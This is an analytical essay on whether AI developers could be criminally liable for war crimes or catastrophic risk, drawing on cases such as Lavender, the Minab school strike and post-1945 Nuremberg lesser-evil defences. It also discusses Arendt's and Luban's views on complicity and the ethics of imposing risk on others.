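No international court has yet convicted a software developer of a war crime committed with AI, so lawyers have to argue from older cases. Liability is easiest to argue when the developer wants the crime to happen. Coco imagines an engineer at an intelligence agency who designs a social media algorithm to spread calls for violence against a minority, knowing that it will increase persecution. If riots and attacks follow, the engineer may be guilty of instigating them, under essentially the same law that would apply if no software were involved.

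The hard cases involve developers who build something for a lawful purpose but suspect it will do harm. Three recent articles suggest different ways to handle these cases.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to treat military AI as a "digital subordinate". A commander can be guilty for failing to prevent crimes that he should have known his troops were committing, which is close to a negligence standard. Scharf and Bazzy argue that programmers also exercise a kind of command, because they choose the training data and set the threshold at which a system marks somebody as a target. Their main example is Lavender, a system that recommended people for the Israeli army to attack in Gaza. Officers reportedly adopted it widely once it was about 90% accurate. Analysts often spent 20 seconds on each name and mainly checked whether the person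 was male. If human review is that cursory, the people who designed the system and the procedure are making much of the real decision.

Coco has good reasons to doubt the idea of digital subordinates. A commander answers for crimes that subordinates commit, and a machine cannot commit a crime because it is not a legal person and cannot have the mental element. Controlling a weapon also differs from controlling people, whom a commander can train, order and punish. Scharf and Bazzy agree that AI has no intent of its own, which makes it difficult to say what crime the programmer failed to prevent. Coco thinks that a superior can still be responsible for how human subordinates use AI. That covers an officer who tolerates 20-second checks by analysts, but not a programmer with no authority over them.

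Scharf and Bazzy also propose to treat developers as accessories, and cite Katanga's conviction as a model of flexibility. They would extend liability to people who "knew or should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards. This goes well beyond the Katanga judgment, which required actual knowledge that a group of people intended a specific crime and held that knowledge of a general criminal intention was not enough. A programmer who merely ought to have known that a targeting system was unreliable would not meet that test, both because the programmer lacked actual knowledge and because a system's unreliability is not a group's intention to commit a specific crime. Scharf and Bazzy may be right that the law should be looser, since a strict knowledge test rewards developers for not asking questions, but their proposal would require changing it.

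In *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, Winter (2021) argues that almost no developers would be liable for ordinary aiding and abetting. Other scholars had compared developers to the suppliers of Zyklon B. Winter cites a 1999 judgment to reply that an accomplice's acts must be specifically directed at helping a particular crime, and programmers hardly ever aim at one. Coco is more willing to hold developers liable, because later judgments treated knowledge as enough.

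Winter's alternative is a controversial doctrine called joint criminal enterprise, in its extended form. Suppose that several people agree to drive a minority out of a town at gunpoint, and one of them shoots a resident. The others can be guilty of the murder even though they never agreed to it, if it was a natural and foreseeable result of the plan and they knowingly took that risk. Winter would apply this to people who build and use autonomous weapons, and divides developers into three groups:

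- Military programmers usually know what an operation is for, so courts should presume that they can foresee the crimes that may come of it.
- Employees of defence contractors vary too much for any presumption. Someone on secondment to a defence ministry may know a great deal, and someone at head office very little.
- Commercial programmers often have no idea that an army will use their code, so courts should presume that they cannot foresee such crimes.

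This is a useful way of sorting people, but in most cases the doctrine will not produce the result Winter wants. It requires a common plan that is criminal from the start, as Winter acknowledges, and an ordinary weapons programme is not criminal. Winter at one point describes the common purpose of military programmers as preparing to fight an enemy, which can be lawful. The presumption about military programmers also fits badly with the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judgment in Stakić, which the Case Matrix Network quotes as requiring that the crime was foreseeable "to the accused in particular". The ICC does not use the doctrine, and Scharf and Bazzy, who otherwise favour wide liability, reject it partly because critics regard it as guilt by association.

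### Why foresight of a specific crime is so hard to prove

A developer can be almost certain that somebody will misuse a product and still not know about any particular crime. Among a billion users, a few will be murderers, just as some of a large car company's customers will use its cars to flee robberies. Nobody thinks this makes the company an accomplice. The law requires knowledge of a particular crime, or at least of a particular group's intention to commit it. Most people who train a general-purpose model have no such knowledge, because they finish their work before the customer decides what to do.

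A developer can foresee that a targeting system's errors will cause deaths without foreseeing a crime. If the system is wrong one time in ten and an army uses it on thousands of people, its developers can predict with great confidence that it will mark many wrong targets. But an officer who honestly and reasonably mistakes a civilian for a fighter does not commit a war crime. Coco and Winter both stress that an accessory's guilt depends on someone else's, so if the officer is innocent, the developer has no crime to be an accessory to.

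The gap narrows if recklessness is enough for the main crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted people of attacking civilians when they had accepted that civilians might be hit, whereas the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Coco considers a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before and sends it into a city anyway. Under the tribunal's approach, the general could be guilty if the weapon then destroys a school. A developer who knew about the errors and the general's decision and kept the weapon running could perhaps be an accessory. These facts go well beyond a general awareness that AI makes mistakes, and a prosecutor would need messages, test results or witnesses to prove them.

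### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that at least 165 civilians died, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports at least 175 dead, most of them children.

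Many people blamed AI within days of the school strike in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) attributes this suspicion to reports that the US had used Anthropic's model Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon. But Albergotti's sources, including former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, said humans were to blame.

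What journalists have learned about the investigation supports the same conclusion. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to preliminary findings, the United States was responsible for the strike and outdated targeting data may have caused it. Two sources told Reuters (2026) the same about the data. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* reports that officers at US Central Command produced the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still listed the school as part of the military base next door.

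These findings reached the public through unnamed officials. AP (2026) reported that by early July the US government had neither directly accepted the blame nor formally released the results of its investigation, so it is too early to rule out that software contributed to the mistake, for instance by passing on the old data without a warning. AI certainly had a part in the wider campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon used a system called Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. But none of these reports establishes that Maven, Claude or any other AI system selected the school.

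The Katanga judgment requires a contribution to the particular crime, which here means helping with this strike and not just with the campaign. A prosecutor would also have to show that the strike was a crime. If the officers honestly believed that the building belonged to the base, they probably lacked intent, though a court that accepted recklessness would ask whether anybody had ignored a reason to doubt the data. That question mostly concerns the people who kept and checked the target list. On present evidence, no AI developer is close to being complicit in the deaths at Minab.

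### Roles inside an AI lab

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers is in some ways more exposed to liability than an arms dealer who sells a rifle once. An accessory must have the required knowledge at the time of helping, so a dealer who learns about a murder afterwards is not guilty of it. A lab that hosts a model, however, supplies its customer every day. If its staff discover in March what the customer is doing and renew the service in April, they contribute knowingly from April. The prosecutor at Hamburg made the same complaint about Tesch, that he had found out and kept delivering. A lab that publishes a model for anyone to download is in the opposite position, because it can do nothing about a customer it learns about later.

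The table below uses a hypothetical case in which a lab sells a government access to a model and officials use it to pick out members of an ethnic minority for arbitrary imprisonment, which can be a crime against humanity. The entries are a guide to where a prosecutor would look, but real jobs vary a good deal.

| Role | What they contribute | What they are likely to know | What they can prevent |
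|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Approves the contract and keeps the service going | Perhaps little at first, but a warning from staff would change that | Can end the contract, as Tesch could have refused orders |
| Manager of the government account | Negotiates, renews and extends access | Often a lot, because the customer explains what it wants | Can usually delay or refuse a renewal, much like Weinbacher |
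| Engineer who adapts the model for the customer | Builds the function that sorts people | The request itself may give the purpose away | Cannot cancel the sale, but can decline the work |
| Researcher who trained the general model | Makes this use possible along with countless others | Usually nothing about this customer | Little or nothing once the model is on sale |
| Safety tester | May provide an approval on which the sale depends | What the model can do, and sometimes who wants it | Depends on whether the tester can block a sale or only advise |
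| Employee who monitors misuse | Keeps the account open after an alarm | Possibly more than anyone else about actual use | May be able to suspend the account, or only report it |

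## How courts answered greater-good defences after 1945

A person who knowingly helped with a crime may admit it but argue that something worse would otherwise have happened. Defendants repeatedly raised this lesser-evil defence in the trials after 1945. Judges who took it seriously could respond in three ways.

Judges could decide that the act was justified, meaning that it was not wrong in the circumstances. Firefighters who pull down an empty house to save the rest of the street break no law, and the owner has no right to stop them. They could also decide that the act was wrong but excuse the person. A bank clerk who opens the safe with a gun at her head has helped in a robbery, but hardly anyone would punish her for it. Her excuse is personal, so it does not protect a colleague who joined in for a share of the money. Finally, judges could convict the person but pass a lighter sentence,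 as they might for a man who stole medicine for a sick child when he could have asked a hospital for it.

This difference matters to anyone citing the cases as precedents. A light sentence may show that the judges believed a defendant had good motives, but they still found that the defendant should have acted differently.

### Staying in office to prevent something worse

Ernst von Weizsäcker was state secretary of the German Foreign Office, the senior official under the minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop. In March 1942 Adolf Eichmann of the SS asked the Foreign Office whether it objected to deporting 1,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz, and the SS soon asked about 5,000 more. Weizsäcker and a colleague, Ernst Woermann, approved the reply that the Foreign Office had no objection. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg later tried both men, with 19 others, in the Ministries Case.

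Weizsäcker admitted that he had initialled many things he privately objected to. According to the *Judgment* of Military Tribunal IV (1949), he gave two reasons for staying in his post. He could hold the underground opposition to Hitler together by passing on information and keeping its members in useful positions, and he might be able to help start peace talks. He also made a lesser-evil argument that Jews interned in France might have been safer in the East, because Hitler was having hostages shot in France. The judges noticed that he said only that this had probably been his reason.

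The judges wrote "We believe him" about Weizsäcker's two reasons for staying in office, but treated those reasons only as grounds for a lighter sentence. They held that nobody may consent to murder in the hope of one day ridding society of the chief murderer, because the murder is "a crime of imminent actuality" and getting rid of him is "but a future hope". One of Weizsäcker's own witnesses, Fabian von Schlabrendorff, had taken part in the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler, and he also testified that belonging to the resistance did not entitle anyone to join in the murder of Jews.

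Weizsäcker also argued that the Foreign Office could not have stopped the deportations. The judges returned to this argument in December 1949, in Military Tribunal IV's *Orders and Memoranda on the Motions of Individual Defendants*. The Foreign Office was the only department responsible for advising on international law, and the SS had asked for its opinion. If Weizsäcker had answered that the deportations were illegal and the SS had carried them out anyway, he would have done his duty and the judges would have cleared him. In the original case, one of the three judges, Leon Powers, had instead thought that the office could object only on foreign policy grounds and that it had none.

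The majority's rule required Weizsäcker to withhold his approval, but not to resign or to succeed in saving anybody. The same judges acquitted him over the deportation of Jews from Baden to southern France, because he had neither started it nor carried it out. In December they voted two to one to withdraw his conviction for the aggression against Czechoslovakia, and they cut his sentence from seven years to five. The historian Leonidas Hill thought the remaining conviction unfair, according to *Cooperation, Compliance, Resistance*, a study of German diplomats under Hitler. The conviction does rest mainly on initials on one document, but that document was enough if the judges were right that Weizsäcker knew deportation to the East meant death.

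Franz Schlegelberger, acting minister of justice from January 1941 until August 1942, pleaded that if he had resigned, a worse man would have taken his place, as Famous Trials' *A Commentary on the Justice Trial* reports. This was a better argument, because his prediction came true. Heinrich Himmler, who controlled the police, was trying to take over the work of the courts, and Schlegelberger said that he had stayed to prevent it. Military Tribunal III's *Opinion and Judgment* records that the case against him and the other jurists, known as the Justice Case, rested chiefly on captured German documents that nobody challenged.

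According to the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the judges accepted parts of this defence. They agreed that the courts were under constant attack from Himmler, and they found "much truth" in the fear of a worse successor. Under the next minister, Otto Thierack, the police did take over and murdered untold thousands of people.

The judges rejected the plea because of what Schlegelberger had done to keep his ministry in Hitler's favour. In February 1942 he signed the decree that assigned the courts to try victims of Night and Fog, a programme under which the Germans secretly removed people from occupied countries. The judges held that he bore "primary responsibility" for this, in a passage reproduced by Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German educational website. He also suggested giving people with two Jewish grandparents a choice between sterilisation and deportation. Himmler's police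 would have killed more people, but the judges thought this was little comfort to those who had been through Schlegelberger's courts.

The judges also argued that Schlegelberger's compromises helped bring about what he feared, because once the courts were killing thousands, it was hard to explain why the police should not kill tens of thousands. He eventually resigned, but in their view "he resigned too late". This is difficult to prove, since the police might have taken over sooner if he had left in 1941. The main argument doesn't depend on it, because he was guilty of what he signed regardless of what his successor would have signed.

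The judges had another reason to distrust the jurists who made this plea. A transcript in the Harvard Law School Library (1947) shows that several defendants said they had stayed to resist Himmler, yet claimed not to know what his police were doing. There is also some evidence that an insider could achieve little. Schlegelberger's predecessor, Franz Gürtner, had protested that the police were taking prisoners from the courts and executing them. According to testimony in the same collection, the only result was that the ministry received notice of each transfer.

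The judges sentenced Schlegelberger to life in prison, although they wrote that he "loathed the evil that he did". He was released within a few years because of his health.

### Experiments on a few to save many

In the Doctors' Trial, which ended in August 1947, American judges tried 20 physicians and three administrators, mostly over experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Annas (2024), in *The Nuremberg Code isn't just for prosecuting Nazis*, describes often fatal experiments in which doctors froze prisoners in ice water, exposed them to the thin air of high altitudes and infected them with malaria and typhus.

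The defence argued that Germany was at war, that its soldiers were dying of cold and disease, and that experiments on a few hundred prisoners might save many thousands of people. Gerhard Rose, a specialist in tropical medicine, had openly protested in 1943 against typhus vaccine tests at Buchenwald, in which doctors deliberately infected prisoners, but he later arranged for the same doctors to test another vaccine. At the trial he argued that the choice was between sacrificing some people picked for the purpose and leaving far more to die by chance. The judges found that he had overcome his scruples and taken part, and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

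Defence lawyers also compared the German experiments with research elsewhere. During the war, American doctors had infected inmates of Stateville prison in Illinois with malaria, and decades earlier others had experimented on condemned prisoners in the Philippines. The lawyers were partly trying to embarrass the prosecution, but they also had a serious argument that doctors everywhere accepted some danger to prisoners for the public good, so the defendants had broken no rule that other countries followed.

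Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist who testified for the prosecution, answered that the prisoners at Stateville were volunteers. This was a large difference, because they could refuse and the doctors meant them to survive. But Ivy made the American record sound better than it was. He told the court what an ethics committee thought of the prison research, and historians later found that the committee had not yet met. Prisoners who hope for early release are also not entirely free to refuse. The comparison showed that medical standards in other countries were loose, but not that any of them accepted forced experiments that doctors expected to be fatal.

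The judges did not reject the idea that results can justify research on people, but they listed ten conditions for it, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", which means that the person must understand the risks and be free from force and deceit. Everyone who starts, directs or takes part in an experiment has a personal duty to check that consent and may not leave this to somebody else. A subject may stop at any time.

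Other conditions limit the danger even to people who consent. Doctors may not begin an experiment if they have reason to believe it will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when they are also subjects. The risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and the scientist in charge must stop the experiment if injury or death becomes likely.

The Nuremberg Code uses expected benefit only to limit the risk that volunteers may run, and benefit cannot replace consent. A scientist who was certain of curing cancer could not force one person into a dangerous trial, however many lives the cure would save. The same kind of moral constraint forbids a surgeon from killing a visitor and using his organs to save other patients.

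According to Annas, the US Department of Defense adopted the Nuremberg Code's principles in 1953, and a UN covenant later banned medical or scientific experiments without free consent. Some doctors distanced themselves from the Code because judges had written it. The World Medical Association's own guidelines, the Helsinki Declaration, allowed a doctor to keep silent if that seemed best for the patient.

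Annas strongly supports the Code but doubts that it can deal with research that endangers everybody, such as work that makes a virus more deadly. He thinks AI might pose dangers of this kind too. A laboratory can ask 30 volunteers for their consent and let any of them leave, but it cannot do this with the world's population. Annas would require multinational, democratic debate and approval for such research. This would replace individual consent with a political decision, which gives much weaker protection to anyone who votes against the research.

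### Doctors who saved some patients by giving up others

German courts tried defendants who could point to people they had saved. Between January 1940 and August 1941, in a programme called Aktion T4, the Nazi state gassed about 70,000 psychiatric patients and people with disabilities. Hospitals filled in a form for each patient, assessors marked those to be killed, and transports took them to killing centres. Some hospital doctors and officials said afterwards that they had cooperated to keep names off the lists. They argued that if they had refused, somebody more obedient would have sent everyone.

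A jury court in Münster accepted this defence from three doctors who had taken part in the killing of about 1,000 people. It held that they had faced an emergency that the written law did not cover, and that it was right to give up some patients to save others. In 1949 the Supreme Court for the British Zone of Germany rejected this reasoning. It held that the doctors had acted unlawfully, because human lives have equal value in law and a doctor may not weigh one patient against another. But it was willing to spare them punishment on personal grounds if the jury court found that they had taken part to save patients and had seen no other way to do so.

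A court in Düsseldorf acquitted Walter Creutz, the official in charge of psychiatric hospitals in the Rhineland, in 1948. The Supreme Court rejected its reasoning, and in 1950 the Düsseldorf court acquitted him again on the personal ground.

The Supreme Court called the act wrong but did not punish the doctor. This protected the patients' claim on their doctor, which was the same for those who stayed on the list as for those who came off it. If sending patients to their deaths had been justified, a nurse who hid one of them in the cellar would have been obstructing a lawful act. But the court also recognised that a conscientious person might have gone wrong either way, since a doctor who refused to touch the list might have left all of them to die.

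The weakness of this approach is that a murderer can easily make the same claim. The programme depended on doctors to sort patients, and sorting always left some alive. Schmidt (2023), in *Der Freiburger Grafeneck-Prozess*, describes Arthur Schreck, a psychiatric hospital director and assessor for the programme. In 1940 Schreck judged 15,000 forms and chose death in 8,000 cases. He had not rescued the other 7,000 people, because choosing between patients was his job in the programme. In 1948 a court in Freiburg sentenced him and Ludwig Sprauer, the head of Baden's health department, to life in prison. Their lawyers won one appeal and lost another. Both men obtained clemency by the end of the 1950s and served only a small part of their sentences.

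### Acting under threat

Weizsäcker and the hospital doctors said they had acted to protect other people. Defendants who plead duress or necessity have often acted to protect themselves. Courts have sometimes accepted that defence more readily, even though the motive sounds less noble.

Friedrich Flick's coal and steel companies used forced labourers and prisoners of war. Another American tribunal tried him and five associates in 1947. It heard that the state set the companies' output, allocated their workers and treated failure to produce as sabotage, which could be punished by death. The judges accepted necessity as a defence if the threatened evil was serious and irreparable, there was no other adequate escape, and the response was proportionate. They acquitted four of the six men of the forced-labour charge.

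The Nuremberg tribunal convicted Friedrich Flick and Bernhard Weiss on the slave-labour charge. Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought a larger order for railway wagons and helped to obtain Russian prisoners of war to build them. The government had not compelled them to ask for more work. Weiss received a prison sentence of two and a half years and Flick seven, partly for other crimes.

The judges in the later industrial trials greatly narrowed this defence. The IG Farben judges held that necessity does not excuse a man who goes beyond what the government requires of him. The Krupp judges thought the defendants had wanted what the government wanted. They also thought that a manager who refused would at worst have lost his position, and Krupp his factory, and that neither loss could excuse the treatment of the workers.

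Dražen Erdemović faced a much more direct threat. He was a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army when, in July 1995, his unit received orders to shoot Muslim men who arrived by the busload at a farm near Pilica. He said he refused, and that the others told him he could hand over his rifle and stand with the victims. The unit killed about 1,200 people, and he thought he had shot about 70 of them.

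In 1997 the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in Erdemović's case, by three votes to two, that duress can never fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people, though it can reduce his sentence. Two judges in the majority, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, wanted the law to make clear that soldiers may not save themselves in this way. Cassese dissented. If the men on the buses were going to die whatever Erdemović did, refusing would only have added his death to theirs, and Cassese did not think criminal law should demand that. The appeal judges sent the case back because Erdemović had not understood his guilty plea, and in 1998 he was sentenced to five years instead of the original ten.

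The Rome Statute, adopted a few months later, came closer to Cassese's view. Under Article 31, duress can exclude criminal responsibility altogether, with no exception for killing. The person must face a threat of imminent death, or of imminent or continuing serious bodily harm, to themselves or someone else. They must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they seek to avoid. It is unclear how this last condition would apply to a man who shoots 70 people to save one, even if others would have killed all 70 anyway.

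Article 31 allows for threats to other people, so it might cover a doctor who gives up three patients to keep thirty off the next morning's bus. It would not cover Schlegelberger, who feared what a successor might do later. The International Criminal Court has also been strict about whether a defendant could have escaped. In 2021 it rejected a plea of duress from Dominic Ongwen, a commander in a Ugandan rebel army that had abducted him as a child. The judges found that he had had realistic opportunities to leave and had risen through the ranks instead.

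### What made a plea fail

The judges in Weizsäcker's case stressed that the harm was certain and present, while the benefit was speculative and future. Such a plea is weak even on consequentialist grounds, because a benefit that may never arrive should count for less. But uncertainty cannot fully explain the rulings. Schlegelberger was right that a worse man would succeed him, and the doctors in Münster did get patients off the lists, yet the higher courts did not find that either had acted rightly.

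It seems more important that each defendant helped to harm people who had not agreed to it and gained nothing from it. The judges whose decisions stood would not accept any benefit as a justification for causing death, but they had more discretion over lesser harms. That probably explains why a court acquitted four of Flick's colleagues of the forced-labour charge, although the threat to them was vaguer than the one to Erdemović, whom another court convicted.

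Being able to leave weakens an excuse more than a justification. If pulling down a house saves the street, it does not matter that the firefighters could have gone home. But someone who says he had no choice has a weaker defence if he could have left. Schlegelberger retired with Hitler's thanks and a gift of 100,000 marks, so resignation was clearly possible. The moral choice test from Nuremberg concerns this kind of freedom, and a person who says he stayed in order to do good has admitted that he had it.

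### Arendt's objection to the lesser evil

The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had fled Germany in 1933, thought the argument was mistaken in politics as well as in court. Her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* discusses the many Germans who said they had "stayed on the job" to prevent worse things, and who accused those who withdrew from public life of thinking only about their own souls. Arendt conceded that this might have made sense if they had tried to overthrow Hitler early on. But most of them were civil servants, not conspirators, and the regime needed their expertise to function.

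Arendt's best-known objection is that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". A person who accepts something bad as a regrettable necessity soon gets used to it and stops noticing how much they have accepted. Arendt also argued that governments exploit this. The Nazis introduced measures against the Jews step by step, and at each step, until nothing worse was possible, people said that refusing to cooperate would make things worse.

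The second argument is stronger because it shows how a series of choices that each look reasonable can end in disaster. An official who compares today's measure only with tomorrow's threat will give way every time. To avoid this, the official would have to compare the likely end of the whole series with what would happen if enough people refused at the start, and hardly anyone can do that alone.

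Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, gives the best reply by looking at two lawyers who stayed in their jobs under Hitler and saved lives. Bernhard Lösener, a Nazi by conviction, was the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jewish matters. In 1935 he helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which took away the citizenship of German Jews and forbade them to marry other Germans. He also fought for clauses that made the laws apply to fewer people, and may have saved thousands. Helmuth James von Moltke, who opposed the Nazis from the beginning, was a lawyer in military intelligence. He used the post to argue against war crimes, once alone against 25 others, and persuaded some colleagues to oppose criminal orders. The Nazis executed him in 1945.

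Luban finds that neither man's judgment decayed in the way Arendt predicted. There is also no sign that their resignations would have inspired others. Staying may have made the regime look more respectable, but the lives they saved seem to outweigh that. Luban concludes that Arendt's rule is too simple, but accepts that Lösener is much more to blame than Moltke. Lösener's clauses protected some people, but he still helped write a law that persecuted the rest, and the good he did does not cancel this.

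The comparison also helps to explain the verdict on Weizsäcker. Moltke used his position to object, whereas Weizsäcker, when the SS asked for his objections, kept his position and gave none. Luban thinks that staying is defensible only for someone who keeps trying to prevent particular evils, and who has allies and enough room to act. Without these, staying means taking part in something that one cannot make any better, and it is time to leave. (Some employees of AI companies also say that they stay in order to reduce the harm.)

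This is harder to apply than it sounds, because people can always tell themselves that they are saving their influence for a more important fight. Luban calls this the "effectiveness trap", a term he takes from James Thomson, an American official who resigned over the Vietnam War. Thomson had watched colleagues keep quiet about one decision so that the president's circle would listen to them about the next. Newland (*A Practitioner's Perspective on Complicity and Lesser Evils*, 2021), who worked as a lawyer in the US Justice Department under President Trump, would also ask whether officials missed chances to resist, and whether their skill gave the government more room to do harm, since a bad order may survive in court because a lawyer softened it.

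Prince, in *A Good and Virtuous Nature May Recoil*, is closer to Luban, and would permit service in a government that does evil if the good is urgent enough and the person keeps their moral clarity. Bilsky and Davidson, in *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, fairly object that Luban concentrates too much on individuals. Lösener's memoir can show what he saved by staying, but not what might have happened if the ministry's other lawyers had refused with him. Luban also chose two unusual men and does not present them as typical. Their cases prove that a person can do good from inside such a government, which Arendt came close to denying, but they are poor evidence that anyone else who claims to be doing so is right.

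## Whether a rule about atrocities covers people who impose a risk

In the trials after 1945, prosecutors could point to people the defendants had helped to kill or enslave. Critics mostly accuse AI developers of knowingly exposing everybody to the risk of a disaster that may never happen. None of the seven Nuremberg principles mentions creating a risk.

### Elmore's case for future trials

*Holly's basilisk*, a 2026 essay by Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, is the bluntest attempt to connect the two. Elmore imagines a "warning shot", a disaster bad enough to make the world stop building advanced AI but small enough for humanity to survive, and calls it ghastly to hope for one. The public would then want to punish those responsible, perhaps at "the Berkeley trials". Much of the evidence would come from the companies themselves. According to Elmore, they have talked endlessly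 about the danger while building the technology, asked for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, and kept weakening their safety commitments.

Developers would probably answer that they had broken no law. Elmore replies that the Nuremberg defendants said the same. According to Elmore, the idea of crimes against humanity came only after the Holocaust because there was no precedent for punishing an attempt to exterminate a whole race. By the same reasoning, a new kind of danger could lead to a new kind of prosecution.

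Developers might also say that China or a less careful rival would have built the technology anyway. Elmore sums this up as "the counterfactual made me do it" and compares it with following orders. The developer does blame competitors for the decision, much as the soldier blames his superior. But no competitor can order Anthropic to train a model, or shoot its staff if they refuse, so a developer does worse than a soldier on the moral choice test. A developer who builds carefully does, however, claim to be improving things, which an obedient soldier rarely does. That plea is closer to Schlegelberger's fear of a worse successor than to obedience, and it needs a separate answer.

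Elmore also says that Anthropic was involved in the strike on the school in Minab, but no published evidence shows that its model chose the target. The argument is better without that claim. The rest of it is that a few companies are building something their own leaders say could kill everyone, that nobody forced them to, and that the people in danger never agreed. The Nuremberg judges punished individuals because abstract entities such as states do not commit crimes, and companies are also abstract entities.

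Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical in which the head of McDonald's announces a 25% chance that everyone who eats its burgers in the next year will die. The authorities would presumably rush to arrest that executive. The article argues that AI executives should be put on trial for the same reason, given their own forecasts.

### How developers differ from the Nuremberg defendants

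The men convicted after 1945 had mostly wanted people killed, enslaved or attacked, or had known that others were doing it. A developer who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe expects to avoid one, and usually hopes and works for that. This difference is nearly decisive in international criminal law but matters less in ethics. Someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger does something terrible, even if the stranger has a five in six chance of being unharmed and the shooter sincerely hopes the chamber is empty.

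The SS also chose its victims, whereas nobody at a lab has chosen anyone to die, and lab staff and their families face the same danger as everyone else. That rules out the hatred behind persecution, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable, just as drunk driving isn't acceptable because the driver also risks his own life. Nor does it help the labs much that their potential victims can't be identified yet, since Tesch probably couldn't have named anyone killed by the gas he supplied.

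Training a large model is legal, and the US government encourages it, whereas murder was already a crime in Germany in 1942. Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the Trump administration has been keen to win the race against Chinese companies. Elmore's reply does not remove this difference. Building a dangerous technology is not on the Nuremberg list of crimes, so punishing developers for it afterwards would be retroactive. Elmore may be right that an angry public would not care, but a trial is supposed to be fair even when the public is angry.

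*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton 2026) treats the leaders' warnings as a reason for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. That is a better use of the warnings, because developers would know in advance what the new rules forbid.

AI might greatly benefit the people it endangers, whereas the prisoners whom Nazi doctors froze in ice water gained nothing from the experiments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about AI, building it has more in common with risky medicine than with persecution. But the comparison with medicine only partly helps him, because under the Nuremberg Code expected benefits cannot replace consent.

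Finally, experts disagree about whether advanced AI could kill everyone, whereas nobody at the Hamburg trial doubted that Zyklon B killed people. A court would struggle to punish someone for imposing a risk whose probability it cannot check. But a person who believes in the danger cannot use other people's doubts as an excuse. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to a public statement signed by many AI executives, argued that leaders who think their systems might soon kill everyone should shut down their data centres immediately.

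### When it is wrong to put other people at risk

A ban on imposing any risk would forbid nearly everything, including everyday acts whose risk is too small to justify avoiding them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

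People let their neighbours drive, although any trip might kill a pedestrian. The chance is small, and almost everyone benefits from driving, since pedestrians also use buses and ambulances. Driving tests and speed limits reduce the danger, and insurance pays those who get hurt. A factory that pollutes a village's well and sells all its goods abroad may kill fewer people than driving does, but the villagers have a stronger complaint because they bear the danger while others profit.

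AI developers could answer part of that complaint by sharing the benefits widely. A 75-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept some risk of catastrophe for faster medical progress. A healthy child in a country that cannot afford the new treatments has more to lose and less to gain. Making those treatments cheap would give the child more to gain, but that would be worth nothing if the catastrophe happened.

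Consent can make even a large risk acceptable. A climber may take a 1% chance of dying on a mountain, but a guide may not lead a customer along the same route without disclosing the risk. Häggström accepts that informed consent does not fit projects that affect everybody. If each person had a veto, no large project could start. If a majority could decide, the minority could not opt out, so calling the result informed consent would be misleading.

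Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand, and finds that nothing like this exists. (Annas reached a similar conclusion about research on dangerous viruses.) Truthdig notes that in 2016 Sam Altman talked of letting much of the world elect representatives to a governance board for OpenAI, which never happened. Truthdig also says that the public would vote to end the whole enterprise, but the Pew survey it cites doesn't establish that. Half of American adults in the survey were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and people can be concerned about a technology without wanting to abolish it.

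### What 80 million expected deaths would settle

Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is then 80 million, which is an average over many imaginary repetitions in which either everybody dies or nobody does.

To a consequentialist, the figure of 80 million shows that a 1% risk is not small here, since about as many people died in the Second World War. But it does not show that the project is wrong, because roughly 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that AI might help to cure, and a large enough medical advance could save more than 80 million.

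The consequentialist also has to consider building the same thing later and more safely. If a delay of two years would remove the 1% risk, the delay is worth it unless more than 80 million people would die because of it. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", so by his own estimate the case for waiting is strong, at least if everyone waits.

Häggström mentions that some philosophers would also count the future generations whom extinction would prevent, which makes the loss vastly greater, but he thinks this is unnecessary because the people alive now are reason enough. He also distrusts multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size when the probability is minute, because remote possibilities could then dominate every decision, a concern that doesn't apply to a probability as large as 1%.

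The figure of 80 million expected deaths is less useful to someone who holds moral constraints. A rule against killing innocent people doesn't specify how to treat a 1% chance of killing them. If the rule covers every chance of death, it forbids driving, but if it covers only certain death, it permits playing Russian roulette on another person. The rule therefore needs an addition, such as a limit on the acceptable risk or a requirement of consent, and neither can be derived from the expected number of deaths. By the same reasoning, expecting to save 100 million lives would not automatically make the project right.

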